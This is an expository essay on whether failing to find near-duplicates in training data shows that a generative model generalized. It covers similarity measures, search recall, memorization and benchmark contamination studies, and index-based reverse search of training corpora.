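# What the absence of near-duplicates in training data does and does not show about generalization

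## The argument from finding no near-duplicate

When a generative AI model produces good text, images or code, it may have reproduced something it stored during training, or it may have learned a pattern and applied it to a new case. A common way to decide between the two is to search the training data for a near-duplicate, an item that matches the output closely under some chosen measure and threshold. If the search finds none, people often conclude that the model generalized.

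Dombrowski, Nützel and colleagues (2026) made this argument in *TraceDiffusion* about image generators they had built for sharing private data. The hope is that a hospital could release synthetic chest X-rays instead of real ones, provided no synthetic image gives away a real patient. The generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and make a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. One model works from attributes such as hair colour or a diagnosis, the other from a compressed representation of one person's identity. To check for copying, the researchers chose five source images from a training set of celebrity faces, generated one image for each, and retrieved the five training images closest to each output under each of five measures: the average difference between pixels, the similarity of two kinds of embedding (a list of numbers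 representing an image, built so that similar images have similar numbers), and two scores from a network that judges whether two pictures show the same person. They looked through the results, saw no near-duplicates, and took this as "confirming that both models are able to generalize".

The practice dates back at least to 2014, when *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues) introduced a method for training an image generator against a second network that learns to tell its images from real ones. The paper printed the nearest training example beside the generator's samples "in order to demonstrate that the model has not memorized the training set". Such panels became routine. *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2015) reports growing worry about memorization and adds a filter that removes near-duplicates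 from the training photographs, and *Reducing Training Sample Memorization in GANs by Training with Memorization Rejection* (2022) calls the nearest-neighbour panel the most commonly used check. Language-model researchers adopted a similar check because they worried about contamination, the presence of test questions, or duplicates of them, in the training data. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) recounts that OpenAI looked for runs of eight words that GPT-2's tests shared with its training text. For GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes a check on runs of thirteen words, known as 13-grams. OpenAI had meant to delete the overlaps before training, but a bug left some of them in, and training the model again would have cost too much. The team instead set aside every test item with a suspicious overlap and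 compared the score on the rest with the score on the full test. In most cases the two barely differed. The worry about copying did have a basis, since Lee and colleagues found that more than 1% of the text that language models produced without a prompt was copied verbatim from training text.

The training corpus is all the data used to train a model, including data for later stages such as fine-tuning (extra training on a narrower dataset) and reinforcement learning (training by reward). Held-out data is data of the same kind that developers keep out of training and use to test the model. A model memorizes particular training items when it stores them in a way that lets it reproduce them.

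"Generalization" has two uses. For a model that labels or predicts, it means doing well on held-out data, which is possible even when the model fits its whole training set perfectly. But a diffusion model that has fully memorized its training set only makes copies, so it does not generalize. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, therefore split the idea for generators into novelty, meaning that the outputs are not copies of training data, and fidelity, meaning that they are of good quality and follow the true distribution of the data. They say a generator generalizes when it has both.

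### Five premises

Getting from an empty search to a conclusion about what the model can do takes five premises:

1. The search covered the training corpus.
2. If the corpus had contained a near-duplicate of the output, the search would have found it.
3. If the corpus contains no near-duplicate of an output, the model did not reproduce that output from stored items.
4. An output that the model did not reproduce from stored items reflects generalization.
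5. Generalization of this kind reaches out-of-distribution inputs, or shows capability or understanding.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from a different distribution than the training data, and one has to state how the two differ. For example, X-rays of children are OOD with respect to age if the training data contains only X-rays of adults. Dombrowski and colleagues need only the first four premises, but someone who cites a search that found no near-duplicates as evidence that a language model reasons also needs the fifth.

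A search for near-duplicates may not cover all the training data. In the face example, the researchers started from a model already trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, but retrieved neighbours only from the celebrity faces. That gap hardly matters, because an ImageNet picture is an unlikely source for a celebrity portrait. Gaps can matter a great deal with language models, because many developers keep their corpora private and outsiders have to search the web or a public dataset instead. Where the data is open, a search can cover all of it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) indexes everything that went into the open model OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, some 3.2 billion documents from all stages of training, and looks up exact matches in a few seconds.

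The second premise is about whether the search was good enough, and a much larger audit by Dombrowski and colleagues gives evidence against their own small check. The audit used a separate memorization detector, which had not been used to build the generators, to compare 50,000 outputs per model with all 122,825 face images in the training set. The model that works from identity, starting from random noise, produced an image that matched the person it was working from in 27.0% of cases. On chest X-rays the figure was 47.3%. A match means that the detector places the output close to some training image of the same person, which is a looser standard than a near-duplicate of one photograph, so the two checks do not directly contradict each other. But the small check covered only five outputs, and if 27% of outputs match, the chance that five in a row all fail to match is 0.73⁵, or about 21%.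 The model that works from attributes did much better on faces, but 14.9% of its X-rays matched some other patient in the training set, compared with 5.5% of real X-rays from patients outside it. The paper also shows one X-ray from that model whose nearest neighbours look unlike it, but a single example could easily miss a problem of that size.

Checking more outputs does not help if the analyst then averages their similarity scores. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026) uses CLIP embeddings to measure how similar each generated image is to its nearest neighbour among the 1.28 million ImageNet training images. The average similarity is 0.850, compared with 0.890 for held-out photographs, which cannot be copies made by the generator. The paper concludes that the generator is firmly in the non-memorizing regime. But a generator that copied one output in ten exactly (similarity 1) and averaged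 0.833 on the others would also score 0.850. The average rules out wholesale copying but is weak evidence against occasional copying. Majhi and Bagchi (2026) offer statistical tests for occasional copying, with known error rates, in *The Null Is the Hard Part*.

Even if the corpus really holds no near-duplicate of the output, the model may have put the output together from stored pieces. Liu and colleagues show a story in the style of Tolkien in which phrases such as "I'm going on an adventure" occur word for word in the training data, in Hobbit fan fiction. They also show a correct answer to a combinatorics competition problem in which one line of the calculation appears verbatim in the post-training data. A search for the whole story or the whole solution could miss both matches. Whether such borrowing amounts to reproduction depends on how much the borrowed piece contributes to the output.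 One binomial coefficient, for example, is a small part of a solution. For images, *Memorization to Generalization* (2025) describes an intermediate kind of output, called spurious patterns, that arises when a model begins to mix training images. The paper does not count these as copies of training images or as generalized samples.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) study what they call semantic duplicates, which are training items that share the substance of a test item in different words. Learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. A model that has stored the solution to a reworded problem can therefore appear original in any search that compares strings.

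Random noise is the plainest counterexample to the fourth premise. Marion and Wu point out that a model that outputs pure noise has perfect novelty and no fidelity. Noise is obviously not generalization, but smaller losses of fidelity are harder to spot. In the CLIP comparison, one would expect outputs to lie farther from the training set than real unseen photographs do if the model does not copy, but also if its images are slightly unrealistic.

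Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, make the point more clearly with a small mathematical model. They place training points on a circle and write down the ideal denoiser for those points, which can return only the training points themselves. They then add a controlled amount of error, equivalent to blurring each point, so that the outputs become training points plus a random shift. With enough blur, a search with a tight threshold finds no near-duplicate, although the model contains nothing except its training points and a blur. Real diffusion models are less crude, but the paper reports a related effect in them. Kaiser and Kollmann added equal noise to training images and unseen images and measured how well the models restored each. The models restored training images better, and the relative gap grew with longer training, larger models and smaller datasets. They call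 this structural memorization, a systematic difference in how a model treats training and unseen data, which exists whether or not any particular output is a copy.

The fourth premise can still be true of good generators. As training went on in those experiments, the models' intermediate predictions became more biased towards the training images, but their similarity to unseen images did not fall. Marion and Wu regard it as largely settled why large diffusion models mostly do not copy: the training time at which copying begins grows in proportion to the size of the dataset, and developers of large models stop training long before that point. Such models do produce images that are both new and good, but showing this requires a measure of quality, which a search that finds no near-duplicates does not provide.

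Public arguments rely most on the last premise. A model that does well on held-out data has already generalized in the ordinary sense, but that generalization can be narrow. Spiesberger and colleagues trained a language model on duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles in story form, and its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on the other half too. Its accuracy on a related benchmark of detective stories stayed flat. They call this pattern shallow generalization. The detective stories are a weak control, since the model scored 28% on them when guessing would give about 24%, and a test that hard might not register an improvement. Still, the result shows that a test item can be absent from the training data and yet be the kind of thing the training data contains.

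### What a match shows and what a failed search shows

A match establishes that a possible source exists. Whether the model used that source is another matter, and Liu and colleagues warn users not to read the documents that their system retrieves as causes of the output. GPT-3 provides an example. Its training text overlapped substantially with LAMBADA, a test in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage, and the overlap appeared to be genuine. Yet the score on the clean part of the test was within 0.5% of the score on the whole. Matches also occur by coincidence. In the audit by Dombrowski and colleagues, 5.4% of real photographs of people outside the training set matched somebody inside it, and no model had produced those photographs at all. (The researchers had set the detector's threshold so that about 5% would.)

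Failing to find a near-duplicate shows even less than finding one. Anyone can inspect a match and argue about it, but an empty result is only as reliable as the search's recall, the share of existing duplicates that it finds.

Suppose the corpus contains a duplicate for 100 of 200 outputs, and the search never reports a false match. With a recall of 0.9, the search finds 90 of the 100 duplicates and misses 10. It also finds nothing for the 100 outputs that have no duplicate, so 10 of the 110 empty results are misses. An empty result therefore lowers the probability that an output has a duplicate from 50% to about 9%, which is real evidence that it has none. The best recall that any single standard filter achieved on the semantic duplicates confirmed by Spiesberger and colleagues was 0.065. At that recall, the search misses 93.5 of the 100 duplicates on average, so 93.5 of 193.5 empty results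 are misses. An empty result then lowers the probability only from 50% to about 48%, which is almost no evidence.

In general, if the probability of a duplicate before the search is p and the recall is r, the probability after an empty search is p(1 − r) / (1 − pr). The starting probability matters as much as the recall. For a famous riddle or a textbook exercise, 90% might be a reasonable starting point, and then even a search with a recall of 0.9 leaves the probability at about 47%. An empty search is stronger evidence if any duplicated item would appear several times, because the search needs to find only one copy. If the corpus were equally likely to contain no duplicates or ten, and the weak filter had an independent 6.5% chance of catching each, an empty result would lower the probability of duplication from 50% to about 34%. Independence is an optimistic assumption here, since a filter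 that misses one paraphrase will tend to miss the next for the same reason. Recall also depends on the kind of duplicate, so a search that catches nine in ten copied passages may catch hardly any reworded ones.

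## What counts as a near-duplicate

Whether a search finds a near-duplicate depends first on the similarity measure and threshold it uses. The same output can have a dozen near-duplicates in a corpus under one combination and none under another.

### The measures, from strict to loose

An exact match is a stretch of the output that appears character for character in the corpus. Whoever runs the search still has to decide whether differences in capitals, punctuation and line breaks count, and how long the stretch must be, since almost any two English texts share the word "the".

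An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens (the words and pieces of words that a language model processes as single units). An n-gram search treats two texts as duplicates if they share at least one n-gram, or some minimum proportion of them, and a smaller n makes the search looser. One shared n-gram can be enough for a match however much the rest of the texts differ, but the search can miss duplicates when the changes are spread out. For example, replacing every thirteenth word of a 100-word passage leaves 93 words in place, but the two versions have no 13-gram in common.

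Developers have used different versions of this rule. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, report that OpenAI's check used runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and runs of 50 characters for GPT-4. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that the GPT-3 check and a study of the web corpus C4 differ in n and in how they clean the text before comparing it, so their results are not directly comparable.

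Jaccard similarity treats each text as a set of words. If A and B are the sets of distinct words in two texts, then

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

which is the number of words that occur in both texts divided by the number that occur in either. It runs from 0 to 1. Peng, Wang and Deng (2023), in *Near-Duplicate Sequence Search at Scale for Large Language Model Memorization Evaluation*, give the example of the sequences AAABB and ABBBC. Between them they contain three distinct letters and share two, so J = 2/3. If one counts every repetition as a separate item, the similarity of the same pair is 3/7. A set also has no order, so "Tom pays Anna" and "Anna pays Tom" have a Jaccard similarity of 1. Some searches compare sets of n-grams instead of sets of words, which brings part of the order back.

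Computing J between an output and every passage in a large corpus would take too long, so researchers estimate it with MinHash. A hash function assigns every word a fixed but random-looking number, and the computer keeps only the smallest number for each text. Two texts have the same smallest number when the lowest-numbered word in their combined vocabulary appears in both. Every word in that vocabulary is equally likely to be the lowest, so this happens with probability J. The computer repeats this with k hash functions, counts the agreements s, and estimates J as s/k. With 64 hash functions and a threshold of 0.8, a passage needs 52 agreements to count as a near-duplicate. The standard error when J is 0.8 is about 0.05, so the method will miss some pairs just above the threshold but very few well above it.

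Peng and colleagues used MinHash to measure how often language models produce near-copies. They split text generated by GPT-Neo-1.3B into 32-token windows and searched for matches in its training corpus, the Pile. About 2.3% of the windows had a match at a similarity threshold of 1.0, 3.3% at 0.9 and 4.8% at 0.8. Lowering the threshold from 1.0 to 0.8 thus roughly doubled the measured rate of copying in the same text. In a separate test of 100 query passages against another corpus, they found no matches at 1.0 and an average of 13 per passage at 0.7.

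Cosine similarity compares embeddings. For two embeddings u and v,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where u · v is the sum of the products of their matching entries and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The result is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A good embedding model can give two texts a high similarity although they share hardly any words. But the result depends on the model. Yang and colleagues note that most embedding models place a question and its translation far apart, so only a model trained on several languages will catch the translation.

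Semantic duplication has no formula, so a person or a language model has to read both items and decide whether they have the same substance. This measure allows the most difference in wording, but it can also exclude pairs that the other measures would count as duplicates, because two texts that share a long n-gram may still pose different problems.

### One problem in two wordings

A math problem might read, "Tom has 12 apples. He gives 5 to Anna. How many apples does Tom have left?" A paraphrase might read, "After handing Anna five of his dozen apples, what number remains with Tom?" The solution to both is 12 − 5 = 7.

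Ignoring capitals and punctuation, the original has 14 distinct words and the paraphrase has 13. They share three (Anna, apples and Tom), so their Jaccard similarity is 3/24, or 0.125. The original contains twelve 5-grams and the paraphrase contains nine, but they share no 5-grams and no pairs of adjacent words.

A slight change to the original turns it into an addition problem: "Tom has 12 apples. He gets 5 from Anna. How many apples does Tom have now?" This version looks far more like the original than the paraphrase does.

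| Compared with the original | Word-set Jaccard | Shared 5-grams | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.125 | 0 of 12 | 7 (same) |
| Addition problem | 0.65 | 4 of 12 | 17 (different) |

The apple paraphrase is deliberately awkward, and a natural one would keep more of the words. Yang and colleagues give a problem from GSM-8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, about a woman who sells her ducks' eggs, with a rewording that a 10-gram search misses. Counted the same way, the two versions share 24 of 55 distinct words, a Jaccard similarity of 0.44. Their longest shared run is four words, so a 5-gram search would miss the pair too.

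A model can learn the answers from rewordings like these. When Yang and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on reworded GSM-8K test questions, its accuracy on the originals rose from 28.7% to 95.3%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, training on Chinese translations of the questions and answer options raised the same model's accuracy on the English originals from 54.8% to 80.9%. The training made 16 passes over the MMLU questions, so a few paraphrases in a web corpus would have a much smaller effect. Overlap searches also produce false matches. They match two MMLU questions about different theorems in group theory because both end with the same list of options ("True, True", "False, False" and so on).

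### Text that a model completes after its removal

A model can get an arithmetic answer right by calculating it, but continuing a long passage word for word suggests that the passage was in its training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind OLMoTrace, tested that inference in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* by deleting chosen training data, training the model again and comparing the two models.

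The researchers first trained models with the GPT-2 design on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. They then gave the models the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether they produced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion parameters did so for about 152,000 of these 50-token passages. The researchers deleted every exact occurrence of those passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. It still completed about 40% of them verbatim.

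Near-duplicates explain part of this. One deleted passage quoted the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, and other pages in the corpus quoted it with an ellipsis or different capitalization. Another was an advertisement for an essay-writing service that appeared on many pages with only the essay title changed. Other passages shared shorter runs of words with text still in the corpus. Some followed a pattern that is easy to continue, such as the ten times table or an index of the letters of the alphabet.

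A stricter filter deleted any stretch of text that shared at least five consecutive tokens with one of the passages. The retrained model then completed only about 1% of the passages, mostly ones involving counting, lists or repetition. GPT-2 XL, a similar model trained on different data, could complete a larger share of these than of the passages still completed after weaker filtering, which suggests that the retrained model was continuing patterns rather than reciting. Liu and colleagues found no sign of what they call creative generalization in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. They traced the neighbours of only a handful of passages, because the search took so much computation, but they found close variants every time. The fall from 40% to 1% also suggests that the first retrained model relied mostly on overlapping text that the exact filter had left in. A search for exact matches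 alone would have classed all 40% as novel.

The researchers then built datasets to make a model complete a text that was absent from its training data. They chose recent texts of about 1,000 characters, including part of a *New York Times* article about the sprinter Noah Lyles and a Google blog post about a quantum chip, and made up to 2,000 garbled versions of each for fine-tuning. Cutting the text into overlapping chunks and padding them with random tokens worked poorly, but replacing tokens at varying positions worked very well. Even a model with half a billion parameters learned to recite the text from versions in which half the tokens were random, because different versions kept different tokens. Switching letters between upper and lower case was also effective, since it turns "quantum" into something like "qUAntUM", which a reader recognizes as the same word but a model processes as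 different tokens. Larger models generally did better, and in some settings a few training steps were enough.

The experiment shows that a corpus can contain all the information in a text without containing any of its longer n-grams. However, nobody would assemble the experiment's data by accident, and Liu and colleagues did not manage to produce the same effect with natural text. In slides about the work, *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, Liu (2025) adds that MinHash does not solve this problem, because it is a faster way to measure the same kind of overlap, and that embedding trillions of tokens costs too much.

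### How much an altered copy contributes

*Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) measures how much altered copies of a passage contribute to a model's memorization of it. To detect the use of a copyrighted book, an author can hide made-up passages in it and later test whether a model has seen them. Developers routinely delete exact repeats from their data, so the researchers tried slightly altered repeats. They scored how well a statistical test could tell passages the model had seen from passages it had not, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With ten exact copies of a 100-token passage in the fine-tuning data, the score was 0.90. With four tokens changed in each repeat, it was 0.87. With a single copy, it was only 0.59.

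The published version, *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026), expresses this as an exchange rate called the exact duplicate equivalent (ρ). The researchers insert a set of altered copies, measure the test score and work out how many exact copies would have given the same score. Dividing that number by the number of altered copies gives ρ. At a ρ of 0.65, for example, two altered copies have the effect of 1.3 exact ones.

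They tested four models with roughly one to three billion parameters. ρ was between 0.60 and 0.65 when they replaced 10% of the tokens, and between 0.13 and 0.19 when they replaced half. In one of the models, they also inserted a random token after every 20 tokens, and ρ was 0.83. Such a copy shares no run of more than 20 tokens with the original. Deduplication commonly deletes only repeats of 50 tokens or more, so it would leave the copy in the corpus, and the model would memorize the original from it at 83% of the full rate. Altered copies are also common in real data. The researchers looked at 100 passages that each occur about 1,000 times in SlimPajama, a corpus whose makers had already removed near-identical documents, and estimated that each passage has around 4,000 further copies within 14 edits. They chose these passages because they occur so often, so the passages are not typical.

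Rewording had a much weaker effect. When Shilov and colleagues had language models paraphrase the passages, ρ fell to between 0.13 and 0.34, and it was higher for paraphrases that kept more of the original word sequences. Replacing 15% of the tokens with random ones, which garbles the meaning, still left a ρ of 0.43. They conclude that memorization depends mostly on shared tokens and only slightly on shared meaning, though they caution that this may differ in larger models. The paraphrase figures do not support the claim in Imperial College London's press summary of the paper, *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026), that reworded text can contribute nearly as much as exact copies.

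These figures are compatible with the large gains that Yang and colleagues got from reworded test questions. Shilov and colleagues tested whether a model had stored the wording of a passage, while Yang and colleagues tested whether it could give the right answer. A paraphrase can teach a model the answer without teaching it the original wording.

### When equal meaning acts like an exact copy

*Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) compares documents by their effect on the model. Training on a document changes the model's parameters, and the gradient describes the direction of that change. If two documents' gradients point the same way, the model learns much the same thing from either. The researchers altered 1,000 web documents in several ways, such as dropping 5% of the words, capitalizing every other letter, or translating the text into Chinese, French or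 German. They then computed the cosine similarity between the gradients of each document and its altered version.

In the weaker models, gradients mostly reflected surface features such as language or capitalization, so several kinds of altered version were no closer to their originals than two unrelated English documents were to each other. In more capable models, the altered versions were consistently closer. Kazdan and colleagues therefore call two documents effective duplicates for a given model if the cosine similarity of their gradients is at least 1 − ε, for some chosen ε between 0 and 1. Under this definition, a text and its translation can be duplicates for a large model but not for a small one.

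This is good evidence of a trend, but it does not show that documents with the same meaning are already interchangeable with exact copies. Two documents can have more similar gradients than an unrelated pair and still be far from interchangeable. The researchers also could not afford to train models large enough to recognize semantic duplicates, so they used exact repeats as a stand-in, which they describe as a worst case. Training on a limited pool of documents did little harm to small models and increasing harm to larger ones. If the trend continues, the finding from small models that memorization follows wording will be a poor guide to large ones.

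### Would a looser threshold solve the problem?

Loosening the threshold can help the search catch paraphrases, but this is useful only if some intermediate setting catches most duplicates and not much else. At the loosest setting, a match provides no information about the output because every output has one. Any English sentence shares a word with some training document, and any two texts have a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.

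For word overlap, the apple problems show that there may be no such setting. The threshold has to be 0.125 or lower to catch the paraphrase, but any threshold that low also catches the addition problem, which scores 0.65 and should be rejected.

Embeddings capture meaning better but have a similar problem. Yang and colleagues explain that a high similarity threshold misses duplicates, while a low one flags texts that merely share a topic. In their MMLU example, embedding similarity did not reliably distinguish a reworded US history question from other questions on the same subject.

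The meaning of a similarity threshold also depends on corpus size. Kazdan and colleagues embedded 192 million documents and measured how close each document's nearest neighbour was in samples of 10,000 to 100 million. Neighbours got closer as the samples grew. The change followed a predictable curve at first, but was faster than the curve predicted in the largest samples. In a corpus of AI-written text, it began to outpace the curve at about a tenth of the size. A neighbour with a similarity of 0.9 is therefore less remarkable in a web-scale corpus than in a small one.

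Yang and colleagues avoid the threshold by retrieving a fixed number of training items whose embeddings are most similar to the test item's, then having a strong language model judge whether any of them is a rewording of it. This method can miss a duplicate that ranks too low to be retrieved, and the language model can make mistakes. But it checks whether two items pose the same problem, not just whether their text is similar.

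The conclusion an empty search supports depends on its measure and threshold. If no training document shares 13 consecutive words with an output, the model did not copy a passage of that length word for word from its corpus. It may still have copied a passage with a few words changed, or learned from a paraphrase or translation. If no passage reaches a Jaccard similarity of 0.8, a lightly edited copy of the whole text is also unlikely, but the search would miss a rewording like that of the egg problem, which scores 0.44. Such searches may be enough for many questions about copyright and privacy, which often depend on whether the model reproduces particular wording.

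Anyone claiming that a model's training data did not contain a problem in any form needs a search with a known recall for rewordings. An analyst can measure recall by planting paraphrases and translations in the corpus and counting how many the search finds, and can measure false alarms by adding problems that look similar but have different solutions. The string filters that Spiesberger and colleagues tried would miss many of the planted rewordings, and judging by the apple problems, loosening the filters would produce many false alarms.

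## Searching training text for the source of an answer

Reverse search starts from a model's answer, or from a test question it answered, and looks for a possible source in the training corpus. People either look up exact strings in an index, or compare embeddings and have a judge read the closest matches. If the developer keeps the corpus secret, outsiders often search the web instead.

### Looking up exact strings

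Scanning trillions of words for every query would take far too long, so a fast search needs an index. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, use a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in the alphabetical order of the text that starts there. For the five-word corpus "the cat saw the dog", the sorted list is:

1. cat saw the dog
2. dog
3. saw the dog
4. the cat saw the dog
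5. the dog

Both occurrences of "the" are now next to each other, as are repeats of any longer phrase. To find a phrase, the computer checks whether it comes before or after the middle of the list alphabetically, then keeps halving the list until it reaches the place where the phrase belongs. This takes about 40 halvings for a trillion tokens, because 2⁴⁰ is about a trillion. In a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, infini-gram counts a phrase in less than 20 milliseconds on average. One machine built the 10-terabyte index in about two days.

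OLMoTrace uses the same kind of index to trace a whole answer. It looks up the text that starts at each token of the answer. If the index doesn't contain that text, the lookup ends where the text would have been, and one of the two neighbouring entries shares the longest possible beginning with it. One lookup per token therefore finds the longest copied stretch starting at that token. Liu and colleagues report that the system takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer of 458 tokens.

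OLMoTrace shows the user only some of the matches. To keep the screen readable, it cuts matches off at the end of a sentence, keeps the most distinctive ones (about 23 for an answer of that length) and retrieves at most ten documents for each. Text without a highlight may therefore still occur word for word in the corpus.

In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) use a compressed index to search 46 terabytes of text. They cut the questions or reading passages of 24 benchmarks into overlapping 50-character strings and called an item dirty if at least 80% of its strings occurred in a corpus. In DCLM-baseline, a large filtered collection of web text, 27.7% of the MMLU questions they sampled were dirty, as were 40.1% of the passages in SQuAD, a reading test. More than 80% of the dirty items in that corpus appeared together with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format. For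 MBPP, a set of beginners' programming exercises, the dirty share was 0.4% in DCLM-baseline and at most 1.4% in any corpus they report. The search is case-sensitive, and changing one character prevents a match for every 50-character string that contains it.

### Searching for altered copies

Some string searches allow small differences in wording. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) represents each word by an embedding, so that a phrase also matches phrases with similar words in the same order, or with a word added or dropped. The number of possible variants grows exponentially with the length of the phrase. The program limits this number by building the variants one word at a time and discarding any that do not occur in the corpus.

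The researchers tried this on 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks. Exact lookup flagged 338 questions, and the softer search flagged 36 more. The researchers inspected those 36 by hand and found that 29 were genuine matches. Of these, 18 had changes such as an extra comma, and 11 were the same problem with different numbers. For example, one benchmark problem gives the sum and difference of two numbers as 25 and 11 and asks for the larger number. The corpus has the same problem with 139 and 19, followed immediately by the solution.

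The program compares texts word by word and cannot match "U.S." with "United States", so it would miss most real paraphrases. Finding an extra 29 duplicates on top of 338 is therefore weak evidence that reworded duplicates are rare.

Programmers alter copied code by renaming its variables, which breaks up exact matches. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues simulated this in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) by replacing some recurring words in code fragments with random strings and then searching for the originals. Their system retrieves the 100 snippets whose embeddings are most similar to the fragment's and ranks them by how many short character strings they share with it. In a collection of 100,000 snippets, it did up to 5.4% better than a standard plagiarism detector on fragments of 60 tokens or more.

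Gurioli and colleagues chose to leave out code with deeper changes. They argue that such a fragment might be a transformation of one source or a generalization over many, so a search has no single correct source to find. The same is true of prose. If a model has read fifty explanations of photosynthesis and writes another, there may be no one document that a reverse search should return.

Yang and colleagues' method, an embedding search followed by a judge, can catch rewordings that string searches miss. But its results depend on which data the analyst searches and what the judge counts as a match. *IronLLM* (2026), a report on compact language models, describes an embedding search of only the fine-tuning data. A language model and then a person checked pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8, and the developers excluded "semantically related but independently constructed examples" from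 their count. For the much larger pre-training corpus, they relied on overlapping 5-grams.

That exclusion makes sense for checking whether the benchmark leaked into the training data, but less sense for checking whether the model generalized. A model can learn the solution just as well from an exercise that a textbook author invented independently as from a leaked copy.

### When the corpus is secret

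*A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) treats closed training data as a separate problem, in which researchers can only analyse the model's behaviour on the test. Searching the web is appealing because it is at least a way to look for an actual source.

A web search is a poor substitute for searching the training corpus. Liu and colleagues note that commercial search engines may drop results for efficiency or profit, and that their indexes change constantly. A matching page may have gone online after training, in which case it cannot be the source. The real source may have gone offline, or it may never have been public, as with licensed books and exercises that the developer generated for fine-tuning.

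A fixed snapshot of the web avoids some of these problems, but snapshots differ from each other. Xu and colleagues found that 2.7% of SQuAD passages were "dirty" in one crawl from early 2025 and 33.0% were in the next. For GSM8K's school mathematics problems, the figure fell from 5.5% to 0.8% between the same two crawls. Someone who had searched only one crawl could have reached the wrong conclusion about either benchmark.

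### Two ways to miss a duplicate

A search can miss a duplicate because it didn't cover the data containing it, or because it covered that data but failed to detect the duplicate. Searching a complete index for exact strings covers all the data but often misses reworded duplicates. Embedding search with a judge detects more duplicates, but it takes so much compute that researchers may only be able to search a sample of the corpus.

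If an item has k duplicates scattered at random through the corpus and the search covers a 1% sample, each duplicate has a 99% chance of falling outside the sample, so the search misses all of them with probability 0.99^k. If the search detects only half of the duplicates in the sample, each duplicate has a 99.5% chance of being missed, and the probability of missing all of them rises to 0.995^k.

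| Duplicates in the corpus | Sample contains none | Search finds none if it recognizes half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 95% |
| 100 | 37% | 61% |
| 300 | 5% | 22% |

If an item is equally likely to have ten duplicates in the training data or none, finding none in a 1% sample lowers the probability of ten from 50% to only about 47%, even if the search recognizes every duplicate in the sample. If the alternative to none were 300 duplicates instead of ten, the probability would fall to about 5%. A 1% sample can therefore make it unlikely that an item has hundreds of scattered duplicates, but it can hardly rule out ten. The search is less informative if the duplicates are clustered, because a sample will usually miss all 300 if they are in one long document.

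A sample is much better at showing that duplicates are common than that they are absent. Three duplicates in a random 1% of the corpus suggest around 300 in the whole corpus, although this estimate is rough.

### Duplicates in the training data of Olmo 3

Spiesberger and colleagues searched the training data of Olmo 3, a later model in the open family that OLMoTrace covers. They embedded a 1% sample of the pre-training text that preserved the mix of sources, because embedding all of it required more resources than they had. They also embedded all of the post-training data, which consists of about 2 million fine-tuning examples, 260,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and 169,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. In total, they compared each test problem with about 350 million texts.

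For each problem in MBPP and CodeForces (a set of competitive programming problems), the researchers first used embeddings to pick candidates from among the most similar training texts. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then classified each candidate as a semantic duplicate or not, and selected matches went through a further grading step.

A search of the training data found at least one semantic duplicate for all of the MBPP problems and 76% of the CodeForces problems. The CodeForces figure depends heavily on how many candidates the judge reads. When the judge read only the closest match from each dataset, the figure was 28%, so a less thorough search would have missed the duplicates of most of the CodeForces problems that have them.

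The judge made mistakes in both directions. The researchers labelled a set of pairs by hand and ran the judge on each pair ten times. In some pairs, the training problem was a more general version of the test problem, so solving it would also solve the test problem. The judge failed to count such pairs in 30.4% of runs for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. The researchers conclude that their estimates are too low.

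For MBPP, false duplicates deserve more attention than missed ones. The judge accepted unrelated pairs as duplicates in 4.5% of runs. If such errors were independent, a judge given 100 unrelated candidates for a problem would accept at least one 99% of the time. The test included only 20 unrelated pairs, so the true error rate is uncertain. The closest match from each of the five datasets gives better evidence. These matches alone included duplicates for 90% of the MBPP problems, while a 4.5% error rate would produce a false duplicate for only about a fifth.

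The definition of a duplicate matters at least as much as the judge's errors. The researchers sorted 2,350 of the confirmed pairs by type:

| Type of duplicate | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Training problem is more general | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |
| Other (translations, complementary problems) | 3.5% | 13.0% |

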